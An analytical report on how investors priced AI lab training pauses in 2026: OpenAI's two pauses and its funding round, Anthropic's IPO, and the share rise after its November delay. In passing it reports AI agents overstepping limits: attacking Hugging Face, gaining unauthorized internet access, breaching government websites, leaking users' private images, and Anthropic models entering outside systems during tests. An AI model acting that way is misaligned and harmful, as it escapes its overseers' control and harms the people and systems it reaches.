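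Higher interest rates tend to hurt fast-growing technology companies, but they can't easily explain why Nvidia fell while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose, and oil prices don't explain it either. Both probably affected the whole market more than the split within it. According to APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026), the indexes recovered some of their losses when oil prices eased later in the day, while the safety debate mainly hurt chip shares.

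A more serious problem is that part of the split predated the essay. By Tiarsmith's figures, Nvidia fell 8.38% over the week to Monday morning, while Meta rose 7.12%. Excluding Monday's moves, Nvidia had fallen about 5% and Meta had risen more than 5% before the weekend. Some investors were evidently already moving out of chips, and Choe says worries that AI shares had become too expensive had weighed on them for some time.

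Alphabet and Amazon shares, by contrast, were roughly unchanged over the week before Monday, so their moves that day are easier to connect with the weekend's news. Talk of a slowdown had been growing before September 12, so investors may already have priced in part of the essay's effect.

Individual companies had other news too. Shares of Oracle, which builds data centers for AI, fell as much as 6.1% in the morning, but the company had also begun a new round of layoffs.

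The fall in chip shares is a poor guide to how damaging a real slowdown would be, because nobody knows how much the weekend's statements raised investors' estimate of its probability. If they raised it by 15 percentage points, the chip index's abnormal return of −5.4% implies a loss of about 36% if the slowdown were certain. If they raised it by 50 points, the implied loss is about 11%.

There were good reasons to think a joint slowdown was still unlikely. Luria pointed out that the labs had not announced a moratorium on training and said that, until they did, "they're not actually slowing down". Luria expected that either everyone would race or everyone would slow down. President Trump rejected the concerns and later called them a hoax, according to The News International. His stance made binding rules for every American lab less likely.

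### What happened to the labs

The two labs at the center of the story were still private, so Monday's prices don't show how their own investors reacted. The nearest substitute for OpenAI was SoftBank, a Japanese company that is one of its largest investors. SoftBank's shares fell 10.7% in Tokyo, by Choe's figures. But OpenAI's decision not to list that year also delayed SoftBank's chance to sell its stake easily, and the effect of that delay can't be separated from the effect of the call for a slowdown.

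Amazon and Alphabet were no better as substitutes for Anthropic than they had been in June, and this time they moved in opposite directions.

The day therefore gives fairly good evidence about suppliers but almost none about whether coordination protects the labs themselves. Chip companies and other sellers of data center equipment looked likely to lose from a slowdown, while at least some of their largest customers looked likely to gain. This suggests a difficulty for any agreement, because the companies with the most to lose would not be among the labs negotiating it but could lobby against it, and Huang had already spoken out.

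The broad market recovered quickly. By September 29, the Nasdaq was 1.8% above its close on the Friday before the essay and the S&P 500 was 0.2% above, based on the closing levels in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower amid AI safety concerns, poor economic data* (2026). Both indexes fell slightly that day after reports that OpenAI had held back a new model over safety concerns and that Anthropic's draft prospectus warned of existential risks. The recovery could mean that investors thought a slowdown was unlikely, or that they expected one to hurt chipmakers and help other companies. The indexes don't show whether chip shares had also recovered.

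Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges alarmed some of the startups that buy the labs' models. A startup that builds its product on someone else's model often counts on the next version being better. It can switch to a rival if only one lab slows down, but if all the leading labs slow down together, its options are to wait or try a lab outside the agreement.

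Chinese companies offer one such alternative. Olson notes that they make most of the best open models, which customers can run and adapt themselves. Some American companies already use these models, she writes, to save money and depend less on the frontier labs. No public count exists of startups that switched after September 12. If many did, all four labs could lose sales even if their positions relative to one another stayed the same.

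## August to October 2026: OpenAI pauses training while raising money

OpenAI paused some of its training before Altman backed the call for a joint slowdown, and paused again less than two weeks later. In the same months, it postponed its stock market listing and asked private investors for tens of billions of dollars. Those investors had to price a lab that had just stopped training its best models, though they had many other reasons to bargain.

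### What stopped, and when the public found out

The first pause came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's August 18 statement, also attributes the pause to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety framework. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and gave no start date.

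*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a model gained unauthorized internet access during a test on September 20. This time OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models altogether, and resumed on October 1. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. OpenAI also decided not to restart the training run in which the incident happened, so it lost some finished work as well as time.

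| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI stopped | reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release | training and testing of its most capable models |
| Length | two weeks from late July | at most 11 days, ending October 1 |
| When the public learned of the pause | August 18, after it had ended | September 25 |
| When the public learned of the restart | August 18 | October 23 |
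| What did not restart with the rest | the largest planned run | the run in which the incident happened |

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay that Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman published on November 30, describes this restraint as coming "at a real competitive cost". In August the company had written of "great cost and delays" to its research, but it gave no figure for either. A lab that wants credit for pausing has a reason to stress what it gave up. In September Altman had argued that the shift toward safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

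OpenAI's expanded monitoring of models in training and testing continues after both pauses. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored, so a fixed stock of chips can support about 17% less of that activity. Over a year, that is equivalent to losing about two months of the activity, which is longer than the two pauses combined.

### Anthropic had paused too

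In August, OpenAI seemed to be pausing alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might now be on different release schedules, because Anthropic had just said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a new report.

About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called Anthropic the second of the leading labs to reveal such a pause. The two pauses probably overlapped, so OpenAI lost less ground to its closest rival than an investor would have assumed on August 18, before Anthropic's pause was public.

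### The postponed listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it "will be a public company in 2027" (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). In the interview released on September 12, Altman said, "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public".

He backed slower development the same day, to give society time to adapt. The two positions are consistent, since a listed company that slows down has to defend the decision to its shareholders. But Friar's remark shows that 2027 was already the plan before the joint call and the second pause, though the July attack and the first pause may have influenced that plan.

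Randall (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that the analyst Gil Luria thought investors need not treat talk of a slowdown as bad news unless the labs really meant to abandon their plans to list shares, use more computing and train more models. By September 25 OpenAI had partly pulled back from two of these plans, postponing its listing and stopping training of its best models for a few days.

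### A smaller round at a lower price

Without a listing, OpenAI turned to private investors. It presented the round to them as an "opportunistic" bridge to going public.

| 2026 | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March | $122 billion raised | $852 billion, including the new money |
| September | about $30 billion sought | $1.4 trillion |
| October 22 | up to $30 billion sought | $1.25 trillion, before the new money |
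| October 30 | about $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
| November 6 | $11 billion received, up to $9 billion more expected | $1.25 trillion |

*OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) gives the October 30 figures, and *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gives those for November 6. The fund managers Coatue and T. Rowe Price took part in the first $11 billion, according to *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (杨, 2026). OpenAI was still trying to raise the rest in December.

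The lower valuation cost existing owners very little. To raise $20 billion at $1.4 trillion, they would have sold 1.41% of the company. At $1.25 trillion they sold 1.57%, a difference worth about $2 billion. The smaller round mattered more, because the missing $10 billion would have covered nearly three months of OpenAI's cash outflow.

Even the reduced valuation was 47% above the one in March, but it may somewhat overstate OpenAI's value. Dina reported that investors from the United Arab Emirates would probably be the largest backers, and that the deal would give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region. A backer that also expects to profit from leasing capacity to OpenAI can afford to pay more for its shares than a fund that would profit only from a rise in the share price.

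### Did the pauses lower the price?

The public learned what investors said in October only through anonymous sources. According to these sources, some investors had objected to the $1.4 trillion price, and some later reduced their commitments as AI shares fell. *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback* (Young, 2026) gives the same two reasons for the lower valuation. No investor in these accounts blames a pause. However, an investor who wants to stay on good terms with OpenAI would rather blame the market than the company's handling of its models, which weakens this as evidence that a pause didn't affect the valuation.

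The August pause is unlikely to have caused the $150 billion drop from OpenAI's asking price. The pause was already public when OpenAI first asked for $1.4 trillion, so the company presumably thought it could get that price anyway. No investor is known to have agreed to it. The $150 billion is therefore the difference between what OpenAI hoped for and what investors would pay, and investors' own estimates of the company's value may not have fallen.

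A pause of this length should also have cost much less than $150 billion. In the earlier pricing example, a lab that paused alone for six months and saved nothing lost 11.1% of its value. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If the loss is proportional to time, it would be 1.5%, or about $21 billion at a value of $1.4 trillion, which is a seventh of the cut. The largest run was on hold from late July to October 1, and counting that whole period as a single pause raises the loss to about 4%, or $56 billion. This higher estimate is too pessimistic, since most training carried on for much of the period and Anthropic had paused too.

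Investors had little reason to suspect that OpenAI was hiding a weak model, because it had just released Astra and could not keep up with demand for it. Signaling theory implies that such a suspicion could have hurt OpenAI more than the lost time.

Revenue is a better explanation for the cut. In early October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had ended September with $50 billion in net annualized revenue. This was much less than investors had believed, and AI shares fell on the news, according to SiliconANGLE. A valuation of $1.25 trillion is 25 times that revenue. At the same multiple, an investor who had expected $56 billion would have valued OpenAI at $1.4 trillion, so a $6 billion shortfall could account for the entire cut.

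Slow growth explains the lower valuation less well, because growth was improving by the time investors were negotiating. Brockman said in early November that OpenAI had gone through a slow first half, but that growth had picked up after the release of GPT-5.6 in June. Investors may have worried more about the cost of that growth. OpenAI had cut prices to win customers, and its operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue. *OpenAI Cuts $150 Billion Valuation as Anthropic Reports $80 Billion Loss* (Ishtiaque, 2026) links the lower valuation to concerns about infrastructure spending and the path to profitability.

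The fall in AI shares probably explains the smaller round better than it explains the lower valuation. On October 30 the Nasdaq closed 7.8% below its October 6 record, but 2.9 points of that came on the last day, so the index was down only about 5% the day before. For the market alone to take 10.7% off OpenAI's value by then, OpenAI would have had to fall twice as much as the index, which is possible for a company with such large losses. But the cut in the valuation came a week earlier, before a run of bad days that included a 12% fall in Alphabet's shares. OpenAI then left its valuation unchanged while the market kept falling, and investors responded by committing less money.

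Anthropic was also about to sell shares. Reuters had reported that OpenAI wanted to finish its round first because the two companies draw on similar investors. Some of those investors may have held money back for Anthropic. OpenAI's postponed listing could also have hurt the round, since investors would have to wait longer before they could easily sell. But Friar had set the 2027 date in August, so OpenAI already knew about the delay when it asked for $1.4 trillion.

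Legal exposure is the hardest explanation to separate from the pauses. Kahn reported that OpenAI's agents had affected government websites in the United States and Australia and leaked private images from ChatGPT users. Anyone harmed could make a claim whether or not OpenAI stopped training afterwards. Because OpenAI disclosed the September incident and the second pause together, an investor who lowered their valuation of the company that day could have been reacting to either.

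Revenue and the market can explain the cut on their own. The pauses may have given investors another argument for a lower price, but they probably account for at most a small part of the $150 billion.

### Pricing a pause that has already ended

On August 18 investors learned of a pause that was already over, so they could no longer sell before the lost weeks, and they knew roughly how long it had lasted. They also learned from the same statement that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, which is alarming but also suggests a strong model. Even with a daily share price, nobody could have separated these effects or picked out a loss of 1.5%.

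The second pause created the opposite problem. OpenAI had resumed training three weeks before KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* and other news reports announced the restart on October 23. News of the lower valuation came out on October 22, so to outsiders, investors seemed to be cutting the price of a lab that was still paused. Investors negotiating with OpenAI may have known that training had resumed, but nothing public shows what the company told them.

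After a pause ends, investors mainly have to price the chance of another one. OpenAI said in September that it might pause again as its models became more capable, 北京商报 reported. The two pauses took up more than a third of the days between late July and October 1. An investor who expected that pattern to continue would treat OpenAI as a permanently slower lab, which could easily lower its value by more than 1.5%, while one who thought the new safeguards would work might subtract almost nothing.

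Experts interviewed for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* doubted that OpenAI would let competitors gain time, and suspected that publicity was part of the motive. An investor who agreed would have seen no reason to lower the price because of the pause.

### What happened to OpenAI's models and sales

The delay to Astra became public on August 10, before the first pause did, in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Customers had the model by September 11, under the name GPT-6 Astra. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that they used it so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to keep enough capacity for existing ones.

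So OpenAI was losing sales for lack of computing power. If it used some of the chips idled in late September to serve customers, the second pause may have slightly increased its sales that month.

The quarterly figures don't show OpenAI falling further behind Anthropic either. Its revenue was a little under 60% of Anthropic's in both the second and third quarters. But Anthropic had also paused some training, and it was too early for a delayed model to have affected sales.

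On September 28 OpenAI delayed a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior. On November 6 Deutscher still described GPT-6 Astra as the company's most capable general-purpose model, so customers had waited more than five weeks for something better. The delay might have happened even if OpenAI had never stopped training, because the model's behavior caused it.

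OpenAI still released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, a version of Astra that outperforms the original on most cybersecurity tasks. Because it is a specialized version of an existing model, it provides little evidence about the largest reinforcement learning run, which OpenAI had put on hold in the summer. If delaying that run made OpenAI fall behind, that would show in later, more capable models, after investors in the autumn round had already agreed on a price.

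## November 2026: Anthropic sells shares after calling for a slowdown

While OpenAI was settling for a smaller funding round at a lower price, Anthropic was preparing its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. Trading began on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, less than ten weeks after Amodei's essay calling for slower development. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). No company had initially raised more in such an offering, although the total from SpaceX's June offering had later risen above that amount.

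Anthropic had also warned in its prospectus that safety work might slow it down, yet investors bought more than $80 billion of its shares. They may have been willing to fund a lab that slowed down, or they may not have expected it to slow down for long.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had already delayed the pretraining of a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its defenses against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. It disclosed the delay in the first public version of its prospectus on October 26, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). Anthropic did not say when the delay happened, which model it affected or whether it changed the launch date, so investors couldn't work out what it had cost. The delay is also weak evidence that Anthropic would put safety before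 profit, because stolen weights would hurt shareholders too.

Anthropic also said that after four of its models got into outside computer systems during security tests, it suspended some of the tests and temporarily stopped the reinforcement learning environments it considered riskiest, according to Radar Digital.

Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and hurt its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). In the pricing formula, this is a warning that s, the lab's share of future profits, could fall.

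Anthropic's legal form makes such a choice easier to defend, because it is a Delaware public benefit corporation. The company explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors of an ordinary company can also delay a product for safety, but they need to argue that shareholders will eventually benefit. Anthropic's directors can defend a delay even if shareholders never recover the lost earnings, and the company warned that these duties might reduce the value of its shares.

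Outside shareholders couldn't vote to end a pause either, because the founders and the trust hold most of the power. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The founders would therefore have the most say over how long Anthropic held back.

Shareholders might sometimes want a delay themselves. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic devoted about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. The company, and therefore its shareholders, would bear any liability that insurers didn't cover.

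Other parts of the prospectus suggested that Anthropic would keep developing AI quickly. Its core plan was to have its models accelerate AI research, and it kept signing computing contracts after the essay. Randall cites a count of $517 billion in commitments made in the eleven months to August. By November 10 the total was $900.9 billion. The two figures may not cover the same contracts, but Rijo found that the commitment to Google alone grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week after the first public filing. Most of these payments would continue during a pause. An investor could reasonably conclude that Anthropic did not plan a long one, though the company could also use the chips to serve customers or do safety research.

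Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and played down how much it would give up for safety. But a week after the first filing, Anthropic added that it was considering policy changes "to keep humans in control of frontier model development", because its estimates for future models suggested that AI might soon speed up its research dramatically. This was probably the clearest warning that the company might hold back.

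### How a warning changes the price

A warning lowers the price that buyers will pay at the start, and it makes a later pause less of a surprise. In the earlier example, a lab is worth $900 billion if it carries on and $820 billion if it pauses alone for six months. Suppose that without a warning investors would see a 10% chance of such a pause, and that a clear warning raises this to 40%. The amounts are in billions of dollars:

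| Chance of a pause, in investors' view | Value when the shares go on sale | Change if the lab pauses | Change if the lab rules out a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, without a warning | 892 | −8.1% | +0.9% |
| 40%, after a warning | 868 | −5.5% | +3.7% |

The pause costs 80 either way, but after the warning more of that cost is already in the price when the lab announces it.

The warning costs the existing owners little because they are selling only a small part of the company. To raise 50, they give up 5.45% of it at a value of 868, compared with 5.31% at 892, a difference worth a little over 1. In return, they get new shareholders who have less reason to feel misled when a pause comes.

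The warning also helps the company in court. Buyers can sue if a registration statement leaves out an important fact, and a shareholder who lost money on a pause would have a weaker case if the prospectus had described that risk. But a lab that never intended to pause would have the same legal reason to include the warning, so it is poor evidence of what the company will do. Anthropic's past delay is better evidence because the company lost time by it.

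Investors may therefore have raised their estimate of the chance of a pause by much less than in the example. Those who agreed with Mowshowitz's reading might even have lowered it, because he concluded that Anthropic would slow its research only if the whole industry did.

### From $2 trillion to $83 a share

Published valuations of Anthropic differ partly because they are based on different share counts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) first counts the 13.1 billion shares that would exist after the offering, worth $1.02 trillion at $78 each. Adding staff options and share awards brings the total to 15.9 billion shares, worth $1.24 trillion. The $1.4 trillion valuation in most news reports implies about 18 billion shares. The 1.84 billion shares that Amazon could get by converting its notes probably explain most of the remaining difference.

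The table uses 18 billion shares throughout, except for September's figure, which came from early talks.

| 2026 | Price per share | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September, under discussion | | about $2 trillion |
| November 10, proposed range | $70 to $78 | $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion |
| November 18, offer price | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| November 19, first trade | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
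| November 19, close | just over $97 | $1.75 trillion |
| November 27, close | $91.88 | $1.65 trillion |

Talk of a $2 trillion valuation continued just after the essay appeared. On September 6, before the essay, traders on the prediction market Polymarket saw about a 60% chance that Anthropic would be worth at least that much on its first day of trading, according to Allmind. Two days after the essay, Randall reported that Anthropic was considering raising as much as $100 billion at around the same valuation.

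The first clear objection was about growth. In mid-October, Anthropic met privately with potential investors in San Francisco and showed them revenue that was still rising rapidly, but more slowly than before. Some of them left thinking Anthropic would have to restrain its valuation target, Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation*. Parekh recounts that the valuation under discussion fell to $1.5 trillion and then to about $1 trillion before Anthropic proposed its range.

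Revenue growth then sped up. Annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July and reached about $71 billion in late September, a rise of roughly 4.5% a month. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* that it was about $81 billion by the end of October, 14% more than in late September. Investors who had worried about slowing growth in mid-October had less reason to worry by the time they placed their orders.

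The stock market had become the bigger problem. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% in the first week of November, after the Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections and investors began to fear stricter AI regulation and closer scrutiny of data centers. Nolan also mentions an investigation by Nvidia's board, and older fears about AI safety that Anthropic had often voiced.

By November 6 the Nasdaq was at most about 11% below its close on the Friday before the essay. If Anthropic's value fell by twice as much as the index, $2 trillion would become about $1.55 trillion. The top of the proposed range was another 10% lower, but companies commonly offer shares for less than they expect them to trade at, to attract buyers. The falling market and this discount could explain the whole drop from $2 trillion, even if investors did not penalize Anthropic for restraint. Part of the drop may also be because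 the $2 trillion figure was too high to begin with, since nobody had ever bought shares at that valuation.

Some investors who sold AI shares in November may have feared regulation that would slow every lab, which would amount to an industry-wide pause. They may equally have been worried about limits on data centers. Neither concern is an objection to Anthropic holding back by choice.

No investor appears to have publicly named Amodei's call for a slowdown as a reason to buy or avoid the shares. The closest comment came from an analyst, Gil Luria, who had argued in September that investors need not worry about such talk unless the labs intended to stop training models and buying computing power.

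Before the prospectus came out, some observers expected the company's structure to affect the share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount the stock. PitchBook scored its governance at 8.0 and thought the prospectus could move that to anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, so it saw far more room for the score to fall than to rise. The offering doesn't show whether these forecasts were right, because nobody knows what investors would have paid for an ordinary corporation with the same business.

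Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI does not show whether investors discounted Anthropic for its caution. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about 18.5 times its annualized revenue, while OpenAI's private investors were paying about 25 times. But OpenAI had paused training twice that year, and its revenue figure excludes some partner sales that Anthropic would count, which raises its multiple.

### Who bought, and what happened next

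Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to sell more shares than planned, at a price above its range. It had proposed to sell 825 million shares for at most $64.4 billion. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, which implies that it sold about 980 million shares.

SpaceX's June offering raised $75 billion, which rose to $85.7 billion after its underwriters, the banks that ran the sale, used their option to sell extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced a similar option on 123.75 million shares when it launched its sale, which would raise another $10.3 billion if used in full.

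Nolan reported that seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares at the offer price. Google and Nvidia are also suppliers to Anthropic, so a long pause could reduce their sales as well as the value of their Anthropic shares. Their investment suggests that they didn't expect a long pause, though keeping a large customer might have been reason enough to invest.

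According to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026), Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors. Many of them probably knew the company through Claude and had not read the 94 pages of risks.

The shares opened 34% above the offer price, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed 17% above the offer price on a day when American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). A first-day gain of that size is common in new listings. It shows that Anthropic could have charged more, but it doesn't explain why people wanted the shares.

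Anyone who bought at the first trade had lost 13% by the end of the first day. On November 27 the shares closed 5% below their first-day close but 11% above the offer price. The November 27 figures are calculated from the next session's gain, which ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Accepting restraint or not expecting it

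Investors who wanted to be sure Anthropic would not hold back had good reasons to avoid its stock. The company had told them about an earlier delay, its legal form allowed directors to order another, and its founders could ignore complaints. On the first day of trading, Amodei said that the company would not let business or political pressure set the pace of AI development, EconoTimes reported. People who then bought at $83 or more must at least have been willing to take the risk that Anthropic would hold back.

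They also had good reasons to think the risk was small. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy in February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended the change, saying it made no sense to make such a commitment alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic was still signing computing contracts, and President Trump's opposition made a binding industry-wide slowdown unlikely.

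Some buyers may even have hoped for a joint slowdown that protected Anthropic's lead, while strongly opposing a pause by Anthropic alone.

The offer price can't show whether investors expected a pause, because a short one would lower it too little to detect. If a six-month pause by one company lowers its share price by 11.1%, as in the pricing example with no savings, a proportional one-month pause would lower it by 1.85%. That is about $1.50 on an $83 share, even if investors were certain of the pause, and Anthropic's proposed price range was $8 wide. A six-month pause would lower the price by about $9 if investors were certain of it, but by less than $1 if they saw only a 10% chance.

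Most plausibly, investors expected occasional delays of a few weeks and thought a long pause by Anthropic alone was unlikely. That would explain why they said so little about the disclosed delay and talked instead about growth and the market. If so, the offering shows that investors will fund a company that accepts short delays, but very little about whether they would fund one that paused for a long time. A delay announced while Anthropic's shares were trading would be a better test, and one came eleven days after the listing.

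## November 30, 2026: Anthropic delays training and its shares rise

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model, and its shares closed 15.86% higher. No other case comes as close to showing how investors would price a unilateral pause, because Anthropic acted by choice, had a daily share price and made the announcement before trading opened. But the shares had traded for only six sessions before that day, and investors had several other reasons to buy them.

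### What Anthropic delayed

Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel to his September essay. Anthropic moved the start of the model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wants the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, or how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said no specific incident prompted the decision, according to ABC News.

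The delay applies only to pretraining Anthropic's next frontier Claude model. Anthropic kept selling its current models, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and continued the rest of its research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026).

Dozens of Anthropic's technical employees had already moved indefinitely from building its models to working on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now joining them, Nolan reports. These moves could slow Anthropic for longer than the delay itself. They also make the safety explanation easier to believe, because a struggling lab could hardly spare those people.

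Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. The difference gives some idea of how long Anthropic thinks it can hold back while its rivals carry on.

Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Most coverage dealt only with the training delay. A release pause could reduce sales sooner than a training delay, because Anthropic already had stronger models than the ones it was selling.

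Investors may already have known some of this. Anthropic had disclosed a delay to a model in its October prospectus. If this was the same model, anyone who had read the prospectus learned on November 30 only that the delay was somewhat longer and when it would end.

### How the shares moved

Lotz's story for Axios is timestamped 9:07 a.m. Eastern, 23 minutes before the market opened. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% at the opening. At 9:47 they were up nearly 9% and trading above $100, according to 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026). Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026) gives the afternoon price. The shares closed at $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

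| Eastern time | News | Anthropic's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Friday's close | | $91.88 |
| Monday, 9:07 a.m. | Axios dates its story on the delay | not yet trading |
| 9:30 a.m. | | up roughly 7% |
| 9:47 a.m. | | $100.02, up 8.85% |
| by 3:12 p.m. | Axios adds OpenAI's essay to its story | |
| 3:48 p.m. | Reuters posts its market report | $102, up 11% |
| 4:00 p.m. | | $106.45, up 15.86% |
| 8:29 p.m. | CyberScoop reports Anthropic's cryptography papers | closed |

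Counting 18 billion shares, as before, the day's rise added about $260 billion to Anthropic's value.

The gain lasted through the week. The shares opened on Wednesday at $106.65, almost exactly Monday's close, and reached $112.71 by 10:20 a.m., according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026). On Thursday they touched a record $123.18 and were at $119.68 in the early afternoon, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). That was 30% above the last price before the announcement.

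Many other technology shares also rose on Monday. The figures come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

| Share or index | Change on November 30 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | +15.86% |
| Palo Alto Networks (cybersecurity) | +10.14% |
| CrowdStrike (cybersecurity) | +8.31% |
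| Alphabet | +7.35% |
| Micron | +6.73% |
| Nvidia | +1.37% |
| Strategy (holds bitcoin) | −2.54% |
| Coinbase (cryptocurrency exchange) | −2.92% |
| Nasdaq composite | +1.45% |
| S&P 500 | +0.65% |

When one lab pauses alone, its rivals' shares should rise. Alphabet's did, but Xinhua attributes the rise to a note from the investment bank Jefferies that ranked Google's Gemini Neon among the top models. Anthropic gained more than twice as much as Alphabet, so investors were not moving money from Anthropic to Alphabet. Neither Xinhua nor EconoTimes listed Microsoft among the day's notable movers.

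Nvidia's small rise is hard to interpret because the company had lost more than a quarter of its value in November during turmoil over its leadership, and its shares had been down more than 2% earlier in the day.

### Why six sessions are too few

Six sessions provide only five close-to-close returns for an event study. (The first day's gain doesn't count, since most people couldn't buy at the offer price.) With so few returns, an analyst has to take β from another source and can only guess the size of a normal daily move.

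The shares were also volatile in those sessions. They were down more than 10% at one point on their second day, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*. They fell as low as $73.85 the next week, well under the $83 offer price. On Friday, November 27, they rose 10.98%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). The closing prices imply that a typical daily move was at least 6%, but with so little data it could have been anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Monday's gain would be extraordinary if the typical move was 4%, but normal for a good day if it was 15%.

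Friday makes a useful comparison, because Anthropic's shares jumped then without any announcement of a delay. The table compares the two days using several borrowed values of β and leaves out α:

| | Friday, November 27 | Monday, November 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +10.98% | +15.86% |
| Nasdaq composite | +2.31% | +1.45% |
| Abnormal return if β = 1 | +8.7% | +14.4% |
| Abnormal return if β = 2 | +6.4% | +13.0% |
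| Abnormal return if β = 4 | +1.7% | +10.1% |

Monday's gain was larger than Friday's whichever β one uses. But unless β is very high, Friday's abnormal return was also large, so Anthropic's shares could evidently beat the market by several percentage points without any particular news. More than a third of their recovery from Wednesday's close of about $82.80 came before the announcement.

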